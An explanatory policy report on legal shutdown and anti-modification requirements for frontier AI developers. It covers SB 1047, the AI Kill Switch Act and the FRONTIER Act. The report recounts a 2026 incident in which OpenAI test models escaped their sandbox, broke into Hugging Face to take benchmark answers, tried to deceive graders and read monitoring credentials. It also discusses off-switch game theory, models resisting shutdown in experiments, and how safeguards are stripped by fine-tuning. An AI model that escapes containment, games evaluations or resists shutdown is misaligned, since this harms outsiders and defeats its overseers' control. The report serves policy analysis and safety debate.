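# Shutdown Capability and Safeguards Against Post-Training Modification as Legal Requirements for Frontier AI Developers

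## What do the two requirements ask for, and what must a reader know first?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2024, American legislators have drafted several bills that would place technical duties on these companies. Two of the duties concern what happens to a model once it exists. Under a shutdown requirement, the developer must be able to stop a model quickly and fully. Under a modification requirement, the developer must take care that others cannot easily make the finished model dangerous, for instance by training it further or connecting it to new tools.

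California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, contained both requirements. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, before training a model, developers would have had to build in the ability to perform a "full shutdown". Their safety tests would have had to account for the possibility that someone would modify the model to make it more dangerous, and they would have had to take reasonable care that neither the original nor modified versions would cause or materially enable a catastrophe. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, covers only shutdown and does not require developers to make models resist modification.

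### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte on federal oversight of frontier AI, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns an input into an output. For most practical purposes, the weights are the model. They are stored in files that can be copied, and anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run or change the model without asking the company that made it.

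The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training, the process that sets the numbers in a model, into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the result with less computation and more human labor. Inference is the later use of the trained model, such as when a person asks for a travel itinerary and the model produces one.

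The difference between training and inference matters for shutdown because halting a training run doesn't affect finished models that are already answering users, and halting inference leaves the weights on disk, where they can be used again. SB 1047's definition of full shutdown covered both training and operation. The AI Kill Switch Act lists the ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down, but it doesn't expressly mention training runs. A company that receives a shutdown order under that bill would have to preserve the weights, not delete them.

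### How a model reaches its users

Most people use a model through the developer's own service. They type into a website or an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and inference runs on computers that the developer owns or rents. Users never see the weights. A developer may also let a cloud partner host the model and sell access to it, in which case the developer reaches the running copy through another company's machines and staff. In a private deployment, the model runs in a customer's own environment, which suits a hospital or government agency whose data must not leave the premises.

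The remaining route is public download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", though most of their developers release neither the training data nor the training process.

Who can stop a given copy of a model depends on how it was distributed. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that cutting the power or network connection may be enough where a company controls the servers, but that doing the same worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do". If the model runs through a cloud partner, the developer may need the partner's cooperation. If it is deployed privately, the developer may need the customer's cooperation, unless the contract and the software leave the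 developer some remote control. After a public download, the developer would have to persuade everyone who holds a copy.

The AI Kill Switch Act takes some account of this. It also covers companies that operate a model they did not train, or a system that incorporates one, and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, if the model and the company's revenue are large enough. A cloud partner could therefore owe the duty too.

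### Fine-tuning, derivatives and safeguards

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital group might train a general-purpose model on radiological images so that it handles them better. The group pays for a modest amount of extra training and benefits from the training the original developer already paid for.

Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, did this on a much larger scale. It turned Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, into a coding model called Composer 2. According to Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor first continued the pre-training on data weighted towards code and then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, in a close imitation of Cursor's real working environment. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports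 that a Cursor employee said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the pre-training. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on the company's own coding benchmark, compared with 44.2 for its predecessor.

Composer 2 is a derivative of Kimi K2.5. SB 1047 used "derivative" for any copy or modified version of a model, so an exact copy on someone else's computer would also have counted. Composer 2 also shows that one product can involve several companies. Moonshot made the base model, Cursor directed the retraining, and Fireworks ran the machines. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot said that Cursor accessed the model through Fireworks, whose platform hosts both training and inference.

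Hosted fine-tuning is one way to train a model on someone else's platform. The customer supplies examples, the host adjusts the weights, and the customer uses the result through the host's service without receiving the weights. The host can inspect the examples, test the new version before switching it on, and switch it off later. These controls restrict only people who have to use a host. Kimi K2.5's weights could be downloaded publicly, so anyone a hosting company turned away could have retrained the model elsewhere if they had the hardware.

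Developers build some safeguards into a model's weights by using post-training to teach the model to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards are external software, such as a filter that blocks dangerous inputs and outputs. Anyone who runs the weights on their own machine can leave the filter out, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats external safeguards on open-weight models as trivial to disable. Refusal training remains in the weights, but fine-tuning can weaken it, sometimes by accident. Tamper resistance is how well a model's safeguards survive deliberate modification of its weights.

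A model can be modified without changing its weights. An AI agent is a model with additional software that supplies memory, a web browser or control of a computer, and lets it carry out a task over many steps. Adding these tools can make a model far more capable, and tamper resistance does not prevent this. In the FRONTIER Act, a "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new risk assessment. The bill's examples are opening a fine-tuning feature, releasing weights and adding a new feature. Developers mostly make these changes to their own products, whereas the modification requirement is chiefly about what other people do to a model afterwards.

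### Where control of the copies ends

Suppose a developer runs a model on its own servers and has also released the weights online. If a dangerous fault is discovered, the developer can shut down its servers within minutes, but downloaded copies and their derivatives will keep running. SB 1047's drafters accepted this limit. The bill's full shutdown requirement covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled, not copies of released weights held by others.

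The shutdown requirement weakens as copies of a model spread, and the modification requirement is meant to protect copies that the developer cannot shut down. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from the Beijing-based group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, point out that many safety practices assume a developer who can restrict access, monitor use, and withdraw a release. Publishing the weights gives up all three abilities permanently, whereas a company that keeps a model closed can still open it later. Tse and colleagues add that anyone who strips a model's safeguards can share the result, so one successful modification may supply many users who could not have removed the safeguards themselves.

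The developer has to build any protection against this into an open-weight model before release. Nobody can impose later improvements on copies that are already out, because each holder decides whether to install them. Theft has much the same effect on a closed model, because the thief holds a copy of the weights that the developer can neither shut down nor correct. This is one reason both SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act contain cybersecurity requirements for the weights.

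The modification requirement has a tension that the shutdown requirement does not. People download open-weight models largely to change them, whether to add a language the developer neglected, to fit a specialized profession, or to build a product, as Cursor did. A model that resisted all further training would lose much of its value to them. The aim has to be a model that still learns radiology but does not learn, or relearn, how to help with a biological weapon. The case for the requirement depends heavily on whether such a model is technically possible.

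### Three meanings of "kill switch"

Journalists and politicians call the shutdown requirement a "kill switch", a phrase they use for at least three things: a technical ability to stop a system, a legal duty to keep that ability, and a government power to order its use.

The technical ability is the oldest of these. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares it to the emergency systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. The paper also notes that whoever has technical control over a particular stopping point, which may lie anywhere from the chips to the network, need not be the system's developer. Salesforce's MuleSoft already sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, though no law obliges its customers to buy it. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an operator can use it to halt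 one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs to keep working.

A law can require developers to maintain a shutdown capability without giving any official the power to order its use. SB 1047 took roughly this approach. It would have required the capability, and a state attorney general who wanted to stop a violation would have sought a court injunction. The AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to maintain the capability and also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to use it after determining that a serious incident has occurred. The maximum fine for defying such an order would be $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

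A law can also grant this power without requiring developers to maintain a shutdown mechanism. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no separate duty to maintain such a mechanism. The federal government has already used something close to this power with no such statute in force. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order effectively shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein.

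People arguing about "the kill switch" often misunderstand each other because they mean different things by the term. A company might gladly build the mechanism and accept a legal duty to maintain it, but still object to a cabinet secretary deciding when to use it.

### How the laws pick out "frontier" developers

Each of these bills is meant to cover only some of the firms that train models. Legislators need a test that a company can apply to itself, preferably before training ends, and a model's dangerous abilities are hard to measure even afterwards. They have therefore chosen quantities that a company can count: the computation used in training, the cost of that computation, and how much the company earns or spends.

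| Bill | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | More than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost of at least $100 million | No revenue test |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Computing cost above $100 million | At least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties above $50 million in revenue with at least $1 billion in AI development spending, and again above $5 billion with at least $10 billion, both over 36 months |

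An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and 10²⁶ is a hundred million billion billion of them. The compute and cost tests are equivalent only at one particular price of computing. If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, then 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million. If the price halves, the same training run costs $50 million. It would then fall outside SB 1047, which required both conditions, and outside the AI Kill Switch Act, which uses only the cost test, but the FRONTIER Act, which uses only the compute test, would still cover it. As hardware gets cheaper, a fixed cost test leaves larger and larger training runs uncovered.

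SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act count retraining differently. Under SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10²⁵ further operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have produced a new covered model and given whoever did it the duties of a developer. Anyone who spent less would have had none. The FRONTIER Act adds the original training and the later modification together. If a base model needed 4×10²⁵ operations and a second company retrains it with 7×10²⁵ more, the total is 1.1×10²⁶, which is above the FRONTIER Act's threshold even though neither company reached it alone. SB 1047 would not have covered either company, because the base model was not a covered model.

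Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that improvements increasingly came from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and a count of training operations excludes computation at the time of use. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can transfer considerable ability cheaply. The report cites a DeepSeek model whose fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting its pre-training.

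The bills give regulators different amounts of freedom to update what is covered. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security would revise by rule, every year, which companies and systems are covered, and would have to consider how developers make their weights available. The FRONTIER Act requires its regulator to consider efficiency gains when setting thresholds, but allows it only to raise them. If a model well below 10²⁶ operations turned out to be as dangerous as today's largest, the regulator could not lower the threshold to cover it.

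Revenue tests, by contrast, are meant to spare small firms the cost of compliance. Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, called the $500 million figure "very, very high" in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* and expected few companies to reach it. But because the test counts revenue from the model itself, a developer that gives its weights away and earns little from hosting them could stay outside the Act however capable the model is, unless Homeland Security rewrote the definition.

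## Why do lawmakers want an off switch and protection against modification?

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act gave their reasons when they introduced the bill. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), nothing currently obliges the developers of powerful models to keep a working ability to intervene when a system behaves dangerously. The argument for changing that runs roughly as follows:

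1. A frontier model, especially one that acts as an agent, can do serious harm while it runs.
2. The harm may spread faster than a court or regulator can respond.
3. The developer is best placed to stop the model, but under commercial pressure it may not have built the means to do so.
4. Nobody can reliably build those means in the middle of an emergency.

If all four claims hold, lawmakers have good reason to make developers prepare in advance. They can test the claims against an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

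### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On July 16, 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The agents carried out the whole attack, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events, and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It did not yet know which model the agents ran on.

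Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. The company had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit security flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks and left off the filters it uses in its products. The test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they escaped it, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and took solutions from its production database. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

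Lieu's office attributed the breach to GPT-5.6 Sol alone, but in its August technical report, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to the unreleased model, a research prototype it had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. OpenAI had never intended to release the prototype.

Hugging Face's security team, using its own AI agents, detected and stopped the activity on its systems before OpenAI contacted it. OpenAI took longer, as the dates in its technical report show. In the last row, a checkpoint is a version of a model saved at a particular point in its training.

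| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity during an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required. |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI takes an internal server that agents had compromised offline. |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume. |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. |
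| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the Hugging Face breach. It stops the active ExploitGym runs. |
| July 23 | OpenAI reports all workloads using that family of research models shut down and locks the weights. |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference related to the prototype, and does the same for its derivatives. |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more checkpoint from the same family. |

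### Would a shutdown duty have helped?

The incident supports the claim about speed. OpenAI found that the agents went from running code on a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. An injunction like those SB 1047 relied on would have come too late. Even on July 16, Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible, so it could not have told a court whom to restrain. OpenAI itself made the connection only on July 20, a week after the main intrusion. A cabinet secretary with power to order a shutdown would have been just as late. Only a developer watching its own systems could have acted in time, so the incident supports a duty on developers more strongly than it supports a new government power.

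OpenAI's means of stopping the models also appear to have been incomplete. When it published the report, OpenAI was still developing one of the remedies it listed, a set of company-wide tools that would let staff find and halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task. The models were running on computers under OpenAI's control, which ought to be the easiest case for a full shutdown, yet staff needed nine days after they stopped the evaluation to find and shut down the last checkpoint they identified.

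The more damaging failure came on June 27, though, when staff looked at an alert, linked it to the evaluation, and advised that the run did not need to stop. A law that required only the ability to stop a run would not have changed that decision. OpenAI has since told its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false positive. It also says that, with the monitoring it uses now, security staff would have received an urgent alert over a day ahead of the intrusion at Hugging Face. A shutdown capability is much less useful without monitoring and a rule about when to use it.

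The evidence on commercial pressure is weaker. OpenAI has not said that staff let the June run continue to save time or money. It did acknowledge that the strict controls it imposed afterwards came "at the cost of research velocity", and a company racing its competitors has a reason to avoid slowing its research. By contrast, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, considers market incentives and legal liability the best safeguards, according to an AFP report in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026).

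Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network and a supporter of the Kill Switch Act, comes close to agreeing with him. Beall argued in the sponsors' announcement that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers from those who can't. If that incentive were enough, companies would build the mechanism without being told to. The case for a mandate needs the further point that much of the harm can fall on outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI tested its models. Liability might make a developer pay for such harm, but only afterwards, and only if the victim can work out who caused it.

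The same AFP report says that a co-founder of Anthropic told the BBC in September that kill switches may need to be mandatory. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that, in the weeks after the OpenAI incident, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing before deployment. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to incidents in which a "deployed" model goes rogue, but a duty that began only when customers gained access would not cover the OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta incidents.

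The sponsors' other example is the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Anthropic was able to withdraw them, so the episode supports clearer legal authority but doesn't show that a developer lacked the technical means.

### Why a system might resist being switched off

OpenAI found little evidence that its models had tried to thwart human reviewers, although they did try to deceive the automated graders. Some researchers still expect more capable systems to interfere with attempts to stop them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the reasoning with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee has a reason to keep running even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't deliver coffee when it is off.

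*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a mathematical problem to look for conditions under which a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot moves first and has three options. It can take an action immediately, bypassing the human. It can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but it is unsure how much the action is worth to the human.

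Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10, with equal chance, and the human knows which. The robot's options then have these average values:

- Act immediately: ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0.
- Switch itself off: 0.
- Propose and wait: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, because the human stops only the bad case.

Waiting is better by 5 because the human's decision gives the robot information it lacks, so the robot has a reason to keep its switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, if the human decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

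The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it puts the chance of +10 at 90%, acting immediately is worth 8 on average and waiting is worth 9. If it is certain of +10, both are worth 10, so it gains nothing from consulting anyone.

Human error can make waiting the worse choice. Suppose the human makes the wrong call 20% of the time in either case. For the robot that is 90% confident, waiting is now worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 7, which is less than the 8 it expects from acting alone. In this example, waiting is better only if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's chance of being wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a similar trade-off using a model in which people err mostly when little is at stake. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the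 toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of robot beliefs and human mistakes, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice.

The result can also fail when the human makes no mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases in which the human and the AI each know something the other doesn't. In one, an AI assistant knows which version of the operating system its file-deletion code suits, but only the user knows which version is installed. If the assistant always waits for approval, the best average score is 1. If it runs the older type of code without asking and seeks approval only for the newer type, which can crash the computer, the average is 1.75. So even an assistant that fully shares the user's goals will sometimes act without the user's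 approval. Giving the human more information does not reliably fix this, and in some of the paper's examples it makes the assistant defer less.

All of these results assume a robot that is trying to serve the human and knows that it may have misunderstood what the human wants. Developers cannot assume this of their own systems. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for cheating, such as copying a hidden reference answer. If a system's objective is to get the benchmark right, a human reaching for the switch gives it no reason to revise that objective, and the coffee problem returns. Developers could build in more uncertainty, but a robot that is too unsure of what people want is not much use to them.

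In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that these arguments establish a catastrophic danger. He points out that a system may have many goals, and that some, such as respect for human preferences, could outweigh staying switched on. A catastrophe would also set back many goals, so a system that has reason to avoid interruption in ordinary work may not have reason to avoid it when doing so would cause a disaster. In controlled experiments, some leading models have resisted shutdown to finish a task, although sufficiently clear instructions removed nearly all of it. This resistance is enough to justify a shutdown mechanism that works without the model's cooperation, even if Thorstad is right that it falls well short of showing that future systems will resist when the stakes are catastrophic.

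### Could a dangerous system evade the switch?

An AI system dangerous enough to need an off switch may also be able to get around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that turning off an advanced AI "may be no easier than, say, beating AlphaGo at Go", the board game at which Google DeepMind's program defeated leading human players. In the July breach, OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that the company had built to isolate them. Axios reports that they could also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. A system that can get such credentials might also reach the shutdown controls. The computer security researcher Nicolas Papernot told AFP that if an AI spread a self-copying program, responders would have to stop every copy at the same time, device by device.

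Supporters can reply that most incidents involve less capable systems, which do damage through error, misuse or narrow pursuit of a task and do not resist being shut down. The agents in July were very good at breaking into computers, but OpenAI still shut them down. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system, will probably emerge gradually, so early detection leaves time to intervene. At the highest level of the paper's severity scale, however, corrective measures no longer work.

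This is a good reason to have a switch, but not to rely on it against the most capable systems, because the record of incidents is short and models are becoming more capable. Gradual emergence gives people time to respond, but early signs are easy to dismiss. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had an early sign and plenty of time to act on it.

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, told AFP that talk of a kill switch can encourage the misleading idea that the greatest danger is an AI with a will of its own. He said growing dependence on these systems is the more concrete risk. But the case for a shutdown duty doesn't depend on machines having a will, since OpenAI's agents were just trying to pass a test.

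### The argument for protection against modification

Supporters of the modification requirement argue that a safety test describes only the version of a model that the developer tested. Before release, a developer might ask a model thousands of dangerous questions and record how often it refuses. If someone later strips the model's safeguards, the results no longer describe the model that people are using. A regulator who relied on the original test would be approving a product that others could then change. Supporters conclude that developers should have to account for modified versions too.

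When OpenAI investigated the breach, it measured how often its models tried to compromise computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products. Tests with and without those additions would therefore give very different impressions of the same underlying model.

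OpenAI changed what surrounded the model but did not change its weights. The experiment therefore supports the broad claim that safety depends on the conditions of use, but it does not show how easily fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards.

Not all tests have the weakness that the argument describes. OpenAI weakened the models' safeguards before running ExploitGym to find out what the models could do without them. A developer that tests a model this way and finds nothing dangerous has much less to fear from later tampering, though further training or new tools could still add abilities. If the test finds something dangerous, the developer can try to make the safeguards hard to remove, or it can keep the weights private. The argument shows that developers should consider modification before release, but not that they should release the weights and rely on tamper resistance.

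Safeguards that nobody can remove would also hinder some legitimate users. When Hugging Face began analyzing the attack, it first tried leading models hosted by their providers. The providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a security team studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on its own computers. The company said this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. However, a rule requiring every model to refuse such work, wherever it ran, could have slowed the defense.

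The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the polling and advocacy group AIPI, summarizes a more general objection that premature rules could sacrifice the benefits of AI and cede strategic ground to China. This objection applies more to resistance to modification, which could restrict what people do with a model every day. A shutdown mechanism costs money to build and maintain but takes little away from users until someone activates it.

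### Public opinion

Lawmakers who propose these measures are responding to widespread unease. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) connects the public's fears with the summer's "rogue" AI incidents. In mid-September, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, and 26% saw a moderate one. Seventy percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22% of respondents saw very little risk or none. Respondents favored pausing AI development over continuing it by 48% to 31%.

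Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and that people were much more worried about humans using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humanity. That fear relates more closely to protecting models against modification than to AI resisting shutdown.

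Most of these questions measure fear or broad support for oversight, and a person can want human control without favoring a particular bill. The closest match to the Kill Switch Act is the AI Policy Institute's finding, which the sponsors cite, that 86% of voters support requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Such a question leaves out the downsides of using one. Voters also rank the issue low among their priorities. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from just before the summer's incidents, 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

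## What did California's SB 1047 demand, and why was it vetoed?

California legislators drafted both requirements two years before the incidents of 2026. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored it. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) is the enrolled text, which both houses passed in late August after ten rounds of amendment. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

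The bill's duties concerned the risk that "covered models", meaning those above the compute and cost thresholds, would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A harm didn't count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

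The enrolled text defined the main terms as follows:

- A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model, the operation of any covered model the developer controlled, and the operation of all derivatives the developer controlled.
- A "post-training modification" meant a change to a model's capabilities by any means, such as fine-tuning it, giving it tools or data, removing its safeguards, or building it into other software.
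- A "covered model derivative" meant an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy modified in some way other than fine-tuning, a copy combined with other software, or a copy fine-tuned with no more than a set amount of computation.

### Before training

The bill required a developer to have the shutdown capability in place before it began training a covered model. The duty therefore applied to any model above the thresholds, even a research prototype that its developer never meant to release. When shutting a model down, the developer had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

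SB 1047 also required the developer to write and follow a safety and security protocol (the bill's name for a safety framework) and publish a redacted copy. The protocol had to describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown. Such a rule might have helped OpenAI's staff in June 2026, but the bill let the developer choose those conditions. A company could have set a very high threshold for shutting down, although a court deciding whether it had taken reasonable care could have considered the quality of its protocol.

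SB 1047 addressed post-training modification through several duties. Developers had to take reasonable security measures against unsafe modification of the models and derivatives they controlled, including by sophisticated attackers. Their protocols had to explain how their tests assessed the risks of post-training modification. The tests also had to address the risk of someone using the model to modify models, or to create another covered model, in a dangerous way. Developers also had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

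That last duty was not limited to models "controlled by" the developer. A developer that published its weights did not have to be able to shut down other people's copies, but it still had to take care over what those people might turn the copies into. The bill did not require weights that resist fine-tuning, so a developer could have met the standard by keeping a dangerous model's weights private and screening customers' fine-tuning data. A developer that wanted to publish such a model's weights would have needed another way to keep the risk reasonable.

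### Before release and every year after

Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill would also have required the developer to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that the actions of the model and its derivatives could be traced to whichever of them was responsible. The developer could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

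The release rules also applied to a company's own use of a model, except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. OpenAI's ExploitGym runs would probably have counted as evaluation, which would have exempted them from the release rules but not from the shutdown and security duties.

Each year, the bill would have required the developer to review its protocol, reevaluate its safeguards and capabilities, and send the state attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor annually. It would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, which could include a critical failure of the controls on modifying a model.

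SB 1047 would have allowed fines only if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for a later one, or $10 million and $30 million for a model with $100 million of compute. A developer that never built a shutdown mechanism would have faced no fine until the violation caused such harm or created such a threat. The attorney general could still have sued for an injunction. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), a supporter's guide to the bill, gives the example of a court ordering a developer to fix an egregious vulnerability before any critical harm occurs.

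### The separate duty on computing clusters

SB 1047 also imposed a shutdown duty on companies that operate large computing clusters. Many of these companies rent machines to AI developers. A cluster qualified if its machines had very fast network links and could in theory perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take about eleven and a half days.

When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity and assess whether it intended to train one. The operator would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. *Regulating the Future* (2024), a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes the shutdown duty as covering compute used to train covered models, but the enrolled text also included compute used to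 run models and was not limited to covered models.

The shutdown requirement for cluster operators meant that a second company could stop a model if the developer's own controls failed. However, the bill didn't tell operators when to use this power. The February draft had required a capability to shut down "in the event of an emergency", but the enrolled version dropped those words. The bill also didn't tell operators to consider critical infrastructure, although they may know less than the developer about who depends on a model. Unlike developers, operators could be fined even if no harm occurred, up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a $10 million cap for related violations.

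### How the shutdown wording changed

Two things changed as the bill moved through the legislature: which developers needed a shutdown capability, and which copies it had to reach.

| Version (2024) | Developers who needed the capability | What a full shutdown covered |
|---|---|---|
| February 7, as introduced | Those without a "positive safety determination" | All copies and derivatives on computers and storage devices held or controlled by "a person" |
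| June 5 | Those without a "limited duty exemption" | All copies and derivatives on devices held or controlled by the original developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for some licensed models |
| June 18, proposed amendments | All developers of covered models | Any of: training, a covered model, derivatives the developer controlled |
| August, as enrolled | All developers of covered models | All of: training, covered models the developer controlled, derivatives the developer controlled |

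The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it, required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a positive safety determination. To make one, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, allowing a margin for safety and for later modification. A developer that could do so didn't need a shutdown capability. By June, the drafters had replaced the determination with a limited duty exemption, which required "reasonable assurance."

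The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers could not test a model before it existed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a June 18 hearing, quotes the Chamber's complaint that this put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" and stopped them from training frontier models. The Chamber was right that nobody could show much about an untrained model, but it overstated the consequence, since a developer without the exemption could still train a model if it took the required precautions. The committee proposed abolishing the exemption, also arguing that it made little sense to exempt some models from a bill that treated all models above a certain size as inherently risky. This part of the bill became stricter as a result, because every developer of a covered model would need a shutdown capability.

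The definition of full shutdown became narrower. In the February draft, "a person" could mean almost anyone with a copy of the model, which alarmed people who publish or use open-weight models. The June 5 version named the original developer and cluster operators, and made an exception for models offered on standard, non-negotiated licenses. The Chamber called the exclusions hard to interpret and insufficient. The committee therefore rewrote the definition to let the capability be built into the hardware running a model and to exclude derivatives beyond the developer's control. In its analysis, the committee assured open-source users that downloaded models "will not contain an immutable kill switch".

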